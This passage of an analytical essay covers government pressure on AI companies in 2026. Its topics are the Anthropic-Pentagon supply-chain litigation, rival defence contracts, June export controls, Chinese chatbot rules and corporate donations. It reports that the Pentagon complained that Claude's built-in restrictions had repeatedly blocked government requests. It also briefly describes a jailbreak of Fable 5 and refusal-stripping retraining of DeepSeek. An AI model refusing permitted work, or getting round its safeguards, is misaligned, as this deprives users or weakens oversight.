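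On 25 September the same judges upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude, by the department or its contractors, posed a risk that the law covered. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority pointed to restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude that had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad.

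On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department thought essential, not because the company wanted more regulation of AI. This doesn't fully answer Lin, who had found that officials were punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the Pentagon's demand. They could have done that without caring about its views on regulation.

The majority also concluded that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. It left the president and the defence secretary to weigh the risks.

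Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), she read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, take data from it or manipulate it in similar ways. She thought Congress had hostile states in mind, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

### Where the two courts disagree

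| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the court review? | The president's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Was there a supply chain risk? | No, because nothing suggested Anthropic would secretly sabotage Claude | Yes, the Pentagon had ample support for finding one |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
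| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

Both rulings can stand because they cover different official acts. The appeals court did not approve the president's order or the ban on contractors' private business. The different wording of the two laws may also explain why the courts disagreed about the risk. The majority could accept Lin's view that Anthropic was not an "adversary" and still think it might "manipulate" a product.

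The courts' views of why the Pentagon acted are harder to reconcile. Both courts probably read the same evidence, since Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's reasons before the appeals court came largely from an under secretary's memo. Both also considered Claude's refusals of government requests, though Lin gave little weight to the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because Anthropic had helped to fix it.

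The two rulings also differ on whether the Pentagon had to give Anthropic notice before acting. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August ruling in favour of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker. The judges in that case held that, without a specific reason for urgency, the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it as a Chinese military company. Lin saw no such urgency in Anthropic's case, but the appeals court's majority accepted that section 4713 allowed the Pentagon to act at once.

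If a supplier can be treated as a security risk for openly limiting how its product is used, the government could use the law against almost any software company that insists on licence terms. If the law covers only secret sabotage, the Pentagon may find it harder to remove a product it distrusts from its contractors' systems, because cancelling its own contract with the supplier would leave the product there. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with this problem, and noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it.

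For companies, the most important distinction is between criticising a demand and refusing it. The First Amendment protects the criticism, but it doesn't generally require the government to keep buying from a company that refuses. In the majority's view, officials may respond to the refusal even if the company has also criticised them, as long as the refusal is their real reason. In that case, only the limits Congress wrote into the supply chain laws stop officials from going further than ending the contract, and the majority read those limits generously.

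### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case with all its active judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required. Anthropic also said the ruling conflicted with earlier decisions and with Lin's.

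In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, arguing that Congress's discussions pointed to different threats. He acknowledged that such discussions don't settle what a law means, and judges who stick closely to the text may give them little weight.

Full courts rarely rehear cases, and a majority of the active judges must vote to do so. Morse nevertheless expected the D.C. Circuit to agree to rehear this one. The court had not ruled on the request when he wrote on 20 November, and news outlets had reported no decision by early December 2026. The exclusion stays in force in the meantime, and a vote to rehear the case would not lift it unless the court also suspended it.

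### What the courts could not give back

Anthropic got court relief quickly by the standards of litigation. Lin issued her injunction 27 days after the president's order, and it took effect a week later, whereas Umbehr waited about five years for a Supreme Court ruling that only sent his case back to a lower court. But Lin's final judgment came six months after the president's order and six days before the Pentagon's original deadline for removing Claude. The exclusion applied throughout the 200 days the D.C. Circuit took to reject Anthropic's challenge.

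The courts could not restore Anthropic's position at the Pentagon. A judge can cancel an unlawful punishment but can't order officials to trust a supplier or go back to using its product. By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to competitors' models, and it would probably have had good reason to keep that work there even if Anthropic had won both cases.

Anthropic probably can't recover any revenue it lost because of the measures, either. The law that lets companies challenge the actions of federal agencies, such as the Pentagon, allows courts to cancel those actions but not to award damages. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court also refused to let people sue individual federal officials for damages over retaliation against speech. Umbehr, a rubbish collector, and O'Hare had much smaller businesses than Anthropic, but they could seek damages because Americans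 can sue local governments that violate their rights.

A favourable ruling doesn't necessarily reassure customers. In March the Justice Department told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley. But after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, Law360 reported in *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That may be sensible for a company that depends on defence contracts, even if the law doesn't require it.

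This makes litigation more useful to large companies. Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits at once and keep growing while it waited. A start-up with the same legal rights might run out of money before the first hearing.

### Pressure that courts can hardly review

Lin's finding of retaliation relied heavily on officials' own public statements. The president and Hegseth had announced the punishment and insulted the company in the same posts. Officials who want to punish a critic can easily be more careful about what they say publicly. Lin contrasted Anthropic's case with a 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling on federal employees' unions, in which an executive order survived despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points, because the order itself contained no retaliatory language and had a genuine basis in national security.

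Officials can hurt an AI company in several ways that may leave it no decision to challenge in court. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's ban by "quietly declining" to sign future contracts with companies that ignored it. A company can sue over an unreasonable delay to a permit, but judges usually give agencies a lot of time. Most export control decisions are exempt from ordinary court review, so a company challenging one may have to rely on a constitutional claim, with far less access to the government's reasons.

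Private pressure on partners is unlawful under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, but the target has to prove that it happened. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case brought by people who said federal officials had pushed social media companies to remove their posts. The plaintiffs had not shown that particular officials caused particular removals, since the companies had their own reasons to moderate content. Anthropic would face the same difficulty if a cloud provider that also sells competing models ended its contract with Anthropic after a call from an official.

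Investigations raise a different problem, because a large company has often done something worth investigating. William Moore, whose company made address-reading scanners, lobbied against the US Postal Service's plans for automated sorting. Postal inspectors investigated him and prosecutors charged him with crimes, but a judge acquitted him. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), the Supreme Court held that to win a claim of retaliatory prosecution, he had to show that there had been no probable cause to charge him. By that standard, an AI company facing plausible criminal charges would struggle to get damages even if an official had pursued it out of spite.

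The government can also change the rules for all suppliers. Constantin reported that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless they had prior approval. A company would find it hard to argue that such a rule is retaliation, because it also applies to suppliers that have never criticised the government.

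## How AI companies have complied with state demands

Few AI companies go to court over a government demand, because most comply. They comply in at least four ways, some of which are better evidence of fear than others. A company that obeys a legal order could refuse only by breaking the law or persuading a judge to suspend the order. A company that accepts a contract term could lawfully have refused and lost the sale, and one that changes a product to suit a country's rules could have left the market. A company that complies before officials ask could have carried on as before, so outsiders could learn most from that choice if they knew the reason for it.

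### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted OpenAI to accept an "all lawful uses" term for classified work, which Anthropic had just refused. No law required OpenAI to sell, but it made a deal on 27 February 2026 and published part of the wording the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Anthropic shared the first two, and OpenAI said its agreement protected them better than Anthropic's original contract had.

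That claim depends mostly on how OpenAI delivers the model. OpenAI runs it on cloud servers rather than on devices such as drones, and keeps control of the filters and monitoring software it calls its safety stack. Its own security-cleared staff also work with the military. This is a real difference from Anthropic, which had no technical means of enforcing its rules. A filter can block a request immediately, without the long dispute that enforcing a contract clause may require.

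The contract's wording is weaker. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and no law forbids the military to use lethal autonomous weapons, as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. The clause therefore adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so loosening them later would not weaken the clause. That would strengthen the protection somewhat, but outsiders cannot confirm it because OpenAI has not published the whole contract.

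On surveillance, the first version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Like Amodei, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, worried about AI analysis of data that agencies lawfully buy from brokers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, in text that mentions purchased personal data. OpenAI also announced that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

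The amendment was an improvement, but it did not satisfy the critics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberately", because American agencies have for years described their collection of Americans' messages as incidental to spying on foreigners. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* asked what counted as mass domestic surveillance, and which forms of it OpenAI thought the law already allowed. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract contained the NSA exclusion. He was relying on public information, and Anthropic partly funds the political group he co-founded.

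Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, pointed out that the military decides what is lawful when it uses the model, and a supplier that disagrees can usually only complain afterwards. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but by then the Pentagon would already have done what OpenAI objected to. It is also unclear what happens if OpenAI's filters block something lawful. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which could cover filters as well as contract terms. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, cited records that The Intercept had sued to obtain and reported that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", though the request does not prove that OpenAI supplied one.

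Altman seems to have understood that the filters depended on the Pentagon tolerating them. Tillipman quotes him telling staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". If he is right, OpenAI's protections will last only while its models are better than those of companies with fewer filters.

In return, OpenAI gained access to classified networks and goodwill when the Pentagon badly needed a replacement for Claude. At the end of August, ChatGPT also joined the Pentagon's general AI platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI lost some customers over the deal, though. EFF cited early reports that the rate of ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300%. Altman wrote that he had been trying to calm the dispute but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Axios,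 2026, *Scoop*).

### What Google, xAI and others accepted

xAI had signed first. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February, four days before Anthropic's deadline, that the company had accepted all lawful uses. This probably wasn't a painful concession. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), xAI was the only frontier company making a full bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI's part in that contest was limited to turning voice commands into digital instructions.

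In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose" by amending an existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). The contract includes language against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, but the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reported that it gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI controls its own, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google therefore kept less control than OpenAI did, although it is the larger company and needed the money far less.

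Google did turn down other military work. In February it dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported, but the public learned of this only in April. By quietly declining to bid, a company avoids an open refusal that officials might resent. Companies may have made more decisions like this that nobody has reported, and counts of open defiance will miss them.

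On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* does not give the contract terms. In July Warren requested the terms and asked whether any of the eight had received limits that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic. The answer would show whether Anthropic had been unusually stubborn or had been treated more harshly than the other companies.

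### Why one company's refusal becomes another's sale

The companies that signed may have disliked the term and still had good reason to accept it. Suppose two AI companies compete for $100 million of military work, and each would pay $20 million to avoid helping with mass surveillance. If both refuse the term, the Pentagon drops it and each gets $50 million of work. If only one refuses, the other gets all $100 million of work, which is worth $80 million to it after subtracting the $20 million. If both accept, each gets $50 million of work, which is worth $30 million to it.

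| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company refuses | $50m | $0 |
| Company accepts | $80m | $30m |

A company earns more by accepting, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accept and earn $30 million each, when they could have earned $50 million each by refusing together. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

The real companies were in a worse position than the two in the example. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If he was right, OpenAI and Google would have gained nothing by refusing together. An agreement between them might also have broken antitrust law, which restricts competitors from jointly refusing to sell. And the Pentagon might not have given in even if every company had refused, since Hegseth had already threatened to use the Defense Production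 Act.

Officials apparently saw that competition between AI companies helped them. Warren cited a New York Times report that some officials hoped the deals of 1 May would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. OpenAI had made a small attempt to limit this competition when it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company and to settle with Anthropic. This would have stopped competitors from undercutting OpenAI's limits, but also let OpenAI keep the sale.

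The argument that a competitor will do the work anyway can easily become an excuse. A company that thinks a use is seriously wrong has a reason to refuse even if someone else will accept, and Anthropic refused for that reason. But because a competitor may step in, leaving red lines to individual suppliers works badly. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should settle these questions, and the Pentagon could not escape a law by changing suppliers.

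### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had filters to block that ability. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give either model to any foreign national without a licence, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

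The order came after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, 11 June, but stressed that he was worried about every company's leading models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

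The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side said officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, said Amodei had refused to act and the administration had issued the order reluctantly (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). In both accounts, Anthropic declined to withdraw the models voluntarily. The commerce secretary's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

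Anthropic had therefore refused a request from senior officials and then obeyed an order to much the same effect within five hours.

#### Amazon's part

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but it also sells competing AI models. Roytburg reported that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter, so Amazon had a lot to lose by hurting it. But an analyst she interviewed thought Amazon was losing the race to build the best models and wouldn't mind if the leader stumbled. These competing interests don't establish why Jassy spoke up. He may simply have been alarmed, and he may not have expected export controls.

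Patel had worried that officials would put pressure on Anthropic through its partners. In this case, a partner acted first by giving officials information that they used against the company. Any AI company that relies on competitors for investment and computing power faces this risk, whatever the competitor's motives.

#### Was the security reason a good one?

The administration said it feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter itself gave no reason for the restrictions, though it cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use.

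Anthropic thought the danger was small. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, something defenders do every day. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report. The company was testing a claim made in its own defence, but Roytburg reported that dozens of outside security executives had signed a letter calling the capability normal in any model that can write secure code.

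Officials had other reasons to be uneasy. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had also said publicly how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the company had supplied the legal case against itself by doing so.

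For these reasons, the order was more than an excuse to punish a critic, but it was not well designed. The ban covered British and Canadian users as well as Chinese ones, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it had to switch the models off for Americans too.

Some observers saw the order as more punishment for the Pentagon dispute, but Sacks denied this. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and OpenAI did so. This is some evidence for Sacks's denial, since officials were evidently worried about more than one company's models. However, OpenAI got a request, while Anthropic got an order with the threat of prosecution. That may reflect Anthropic's earlier refusal, or officials may have trusted Anthropic less. OpenAI also knew by then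 what could happen to a company that refused. A person familiar with the June order had told Axios that its ultimate effect would be that companies "will not screw with the White House".

#### How the models came back

Anthropic tried to persuade the government to lift the order. Amodei spent the weekend on the phone, and by Sunday the company's technical staff were in Washington. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks told Fortune (2026) that this had reduced friction.

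On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did and promised:

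- It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests.
- It will give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

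Not all of this was a concession, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had long argued that the state should be able to block unsafe models. The new filter is better evidence that it gave way under pressure. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, yet it blocked the technique even though this made its product worse for ordinary programmers. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's own testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which, if true, makes the original order harder to justify.

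Anthropic obeyed in June after refusing in February mainly because the risks of refusing were different. In February it risked a contract worth less than 1% of its revenue, plus whatever punishment might follow. In June it risked criminal penalties, which can reach 20 years in prison for a wilful breach of American export law. Anthropic did not sue over the June demand, although Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A lawsuit might not have been faster than negotiating. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, and her order took effect a week later. Anthropic negotiated its way out of the export controls in 18 days.

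Anthropic had also confidentially filed to list its shares earlier that month. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, thought that open hostility with the administration could obstruct the listing. The company still criticised the order publicly on the night it obeyed, writing that the action did not follow principles of transparency, fairness and technical evidence. Its statement at the end of June was much warmer but did not withdraw the criticism. This doesn't fit the idea that dependence discourages criticism before it discourages refusal, since Anthropic continued to criticise the order after complying with it.

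### Changing a product for China and India

Chinese AI developers face the most detailed demands about what a model may output. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Developers of services that could influence public opinion must register with the authorities before launch.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 set numerical limits on what a model should and shouldn't refuse to answer. Developers had to prepare at least 500 questions their model should refuse and show that it refused at least 95% of them. They also had to prepare at least 500 questions it should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of those. A developer therefore couldn't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

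Developers comply with the rules by removing forbidden material from training data, training the model to give approved answers, and checking conversations as they happen. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it start to answer questions on sensitive subjects and then delete the answers. People who downloaded the model and ran it themselves avoided the live checks but still got some of the trained refusals. The American company Perplexity released a version retrained to remove those refusals.

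A Chinese company can avoid the rules for public chatbots by serving only businesses or foreign customers, but it then gives up the Chinese consumer market. Openly fighting the rules would be far more dangerous. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Less than two weeks later the authorities stopped the share listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to start. It would have been the largest listing in history. Alibaba, now one of China's leading AI developers, paid an antitrust fine of about $2.8 billion in 2021. Regulators had real worries about Ant's lending, so the speech may not have been the only cause, but size didn't protect either company.

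A public complaint from an Indian minister was enough to get Google to change Gemini. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way, though it gave more guarded answers about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said the answer broke Indian internet rules and several provisions of criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on politics. In March it announced that Gemini would not answer questions about India's coming election, as part of a wider policy on elections.

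Google could have defended the answer, since Chandrasekhar had issued no formal order. But changing it had almost no downside, while refusing could have put employees and a market of hundreds of millions of users at risk. Because the answers were uneven, Google also had a reason to make changes even if no one had threatened it.

On 1 March the Indian government told platforms to ask permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested AI models. It dropped the requirement two weeks later, after Indian founders and foreign investors complained. The rule threatened many companies, unlike the dispute over Gemini's answer about Modi, in which only Google had to defend itself.

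### Complying before anyone asks

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. OpenAI then removed those words but still barred users from developing or using weapons. It said some national security work fitted its mission, and mentioned a project with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to protect open-source software from hackers. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

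In February 2025, two weeks after Trump returned to office, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law but did not rule out any particular weapon.

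Nobody has shown that an official demanded either change. Several things suggest that executives had really changed their minds. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made military technology look more necessary to many people in the industry, and Chinese models were improving quickly. Anthropic and Meta also loosened their rules for national security customers in 2024. Like OpenAI, they did so while Joe Biden was president, so fear of Trump can't explain those three decisions. It might explain Google's timing, but Google had already been moving back towards military work for years, and won a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022.

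The opportunity to make money explains the changes at least as well as pressure does. A company may relax a rule to win a government sale without being threatened or feeling any fear, but the result for the public can be the same. Many executives came to see a moral case for military work just as the military began spending heavily on AI. They probably did not all reach that view independently of the money, though they may sincerely hold it.

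The "woke AI" order of July 2025 made demands only of companies selling to the federal government. It told agencies to buy only language models that followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" meant giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" meant not building in what the order called partisan judgements, such as ideas about diversity, equity and inclusion. Companies could largely comply by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions and test results. If an agency ended a contract because a model broke the rules, the supplier would have to pay for removing the model. Detailed guidance did not come until December.

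No frontier AI company openly fought the order. In October 2025, OpenAI published a way of measuring political bias and reported that its newest models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. The following month, Anthropic released its own test, which compares a model's answers to requests for help with opposing political views. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, just below Google's and xAI's leading models and above OpenAI's.

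These tests gave the companies something to show federal buyers, but they are poor evidence of anticipatory compliance. A chatbot that puts off many users with its political bias is bad for business under any president, and OpenAI had been working on the problem before the order. Meta's conduct is more suggestive because it acted while trying to improve its relations with Trump in other ways. In April 2025, before any order existed, it announced that leading language models had historically leaned left and that it had made its new model, Llama 4, more balanced. But Meta may have been right about the bias, since several academic studies had found left-leaning answers. Proving that a company had given way would require evidence that it had removed something it still thought was accurate or fair, and no such evidence has become public.

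In March 2026, Tillipman reported that the government had later gone beyond asking for neutrality, with the General Services Administration proposing a contract clause barring AI systems from refusing civilian agencies' requests because of a supplier's own policies. The clause would extend the Pentagon's approach to the rest of the government.

### When companies defy a state

Google's partial withdrawal from China is a well-known case of a technology company defying a foreign government. Google launched a censored search engine in China in 2006. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had attacked its systems and tried to read the email of human rights activists, and that it would no longer censor results. In March it began sending Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. Analysts put its Chinese revenue at a few hundred million dollars a year, out of nearly $24 billion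 worldwide. The US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, publicly called on China to investigate the attacks.

Even then, Google kept staff in China and continued to sell advertising. By 2018 it was secretly developing another censored search engine for the country, which it abandoned after protests from employees and American politicians.

Meta defied the European Union from a weaker commercial position. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out ways to meet the AI Act's rules on transparency, copyright and safety. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainty and demands that went beyond the law. Meta earns more than a fifth of its revenue in Europe, so low dependence can't explain the decision. But the code was voluntary, and Meta still had to follow the act. Meta also had President Trump's support. In February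 he had threatened tariffs against countries that imposed what he considered unfair fines on American technology companies, and Kaplan had said Meta would raise discriminatory treatment with him. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, although Trump could have helped them too.

| Case | What the company risked by refusing | Support from a stronger government | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
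| Google in China, 2010 | 1% to 2% of revenue, and future growth | Yes, in words | Stopped censoring |
| Google in India, 2024 | Prosecution and a very large market | None in public | Changed Gemini |
| Meta in the EU, 2025 | Closer scrutiny | Yes | Refused to sign |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, February 2026 | Under 1% of revenue directly, perhaps billions indirectly | None | Refused |
| Anthropic and the export controls, June 2026 | Its best models, and prosecution | None | Obeyed |

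Support from a stronger government may have helped Google in China and Meta in Europe, but it isn't necessary, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon without it. It isn't sufficient either, because other companies had it and still signed the EU's code. Low dependence on the authority is a better predictor of refusal, though total revenue is a poor measure of it. Meta depends heavily on Europe, but its business there depends very little on whether it signs a voluntary code. In these cases, the companies refused when the authority could not lawfully compel them and the immediate loss was small. Five famous cases can't establish a rule, particularly since they leave out most quiet refusals.

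A company can also knowingly take on a new dependence. Anthropic had earlier ruled out Saudi investment, but in July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek money from the Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without Gulf money.

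Amodei wanted investors with no control over Anthropic, and he still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf. But he saw that the hope of further investment could give Gulf governments some soft power over the company. He planned to find out how much money it could raise without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for any. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round that September. In February 2026, the month Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX helped lead a $30 billion round. No public evidence shows that either investor has asked for a concession, but investors make such requests in private, and Amodei's plan became public only through a leak.

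## Praise, donations and silence

A company can please officials by praising them, giving money to their projects, or keeping quiet when it disagrees. These gestures are easy for a large company and don't require it to sign a contract or change a product, so if growth makes companies more deferential, the change should appear here first. The gestures are also hard to interpret, because a company that agrees with officials can behave the same way as one that fears them.

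### Why silence is hard to measure

Suppose an executive follows fifty government decisions in a year, disagrees with ten and publicly criticises two. Outsiders see her stay silent on forty-eight, though she disagrees with only eight of those. If she then becomes too frightened to criticise anything, they see her stay silent on all fifty. She has lost all her willingness to speak, but the visible difference is two statements, which could easily be chance.

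Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement twice, which makes it a good case for comparing how companies responded. In 2017 Apple's Tim Cook, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk all criticised the withdrawal, and Musk quit Trump's advisory councils over it. Public Citizen found that they said nothing in 2025. They may have been afraid, or they may have learned from 2017, when protesting achieved nothing. Their interests had also changed. The companies now wanted a great deal of electricity quickly, some of it from gas, and would have looked hypocritical complaining about climate policy, while Musk was about to start working for the administration.

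Outsiders occasionally learn what a company decided not to say. In April 2025 a news outlet reported that Amazon would show shoppers how much Trump's tariffs added to prices. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called this a "hostile and political act", and Trump phoned Jeff Bezos. Amazon said that one team had considered the idea for a low-cost part of its site but that the company had never approved it, so there was no plan to withdraw. Trump said that Bezos "solved the problem very quickly", which, if true, would mean that Amazon withheld accurate information from its customers because the president was angry.

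### Gifts and praise

Technology companies and their executives gave $35 million of the record $239 million that Trump raised for his January 2025 inauguration, by Public Citizen's count. Many gave exactly $1 million. Companies often donate to inaugurations, but Amazon's latest donation was much larger than its earlier ones. It gave about $58,000 for Trump's first inauguration in 2017, about $276,000 for Biden's and $1 million in cash for Trump's second. The 2025 donation was about seventeen times the 2017 one, while Amazon's revenue had grown less than fivefold, so the company's growth explains only part of the increase.

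The ballroom Trump is building at the White House drew much larger sums. *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump's ballroom, Washington Post says* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a confidential list of 67 donations worth $333 million. Nvidia and Apple tied with two other donors for the largest donation, at $25 million each. Google's $22 million came from settling Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from YouTube. Microsoft gave $10 million, and Amazon and Meta $5 million each, according to *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies.

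The Washington Post found that about half the money came from companies that had held federal contracts during Trump's second term, or from their executives. Most very large American companies sell something to the government, so this share is less revealing than the $77 million given anonymously. A company that gives to a public building usually wants the public to know. If it asks for anonymity, the main people who can be grateful are the officials who know about the gift. Leavitt defended the arrangement in a statement that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted, saying that the same critics "would complain if taxpayers were footing the bill".

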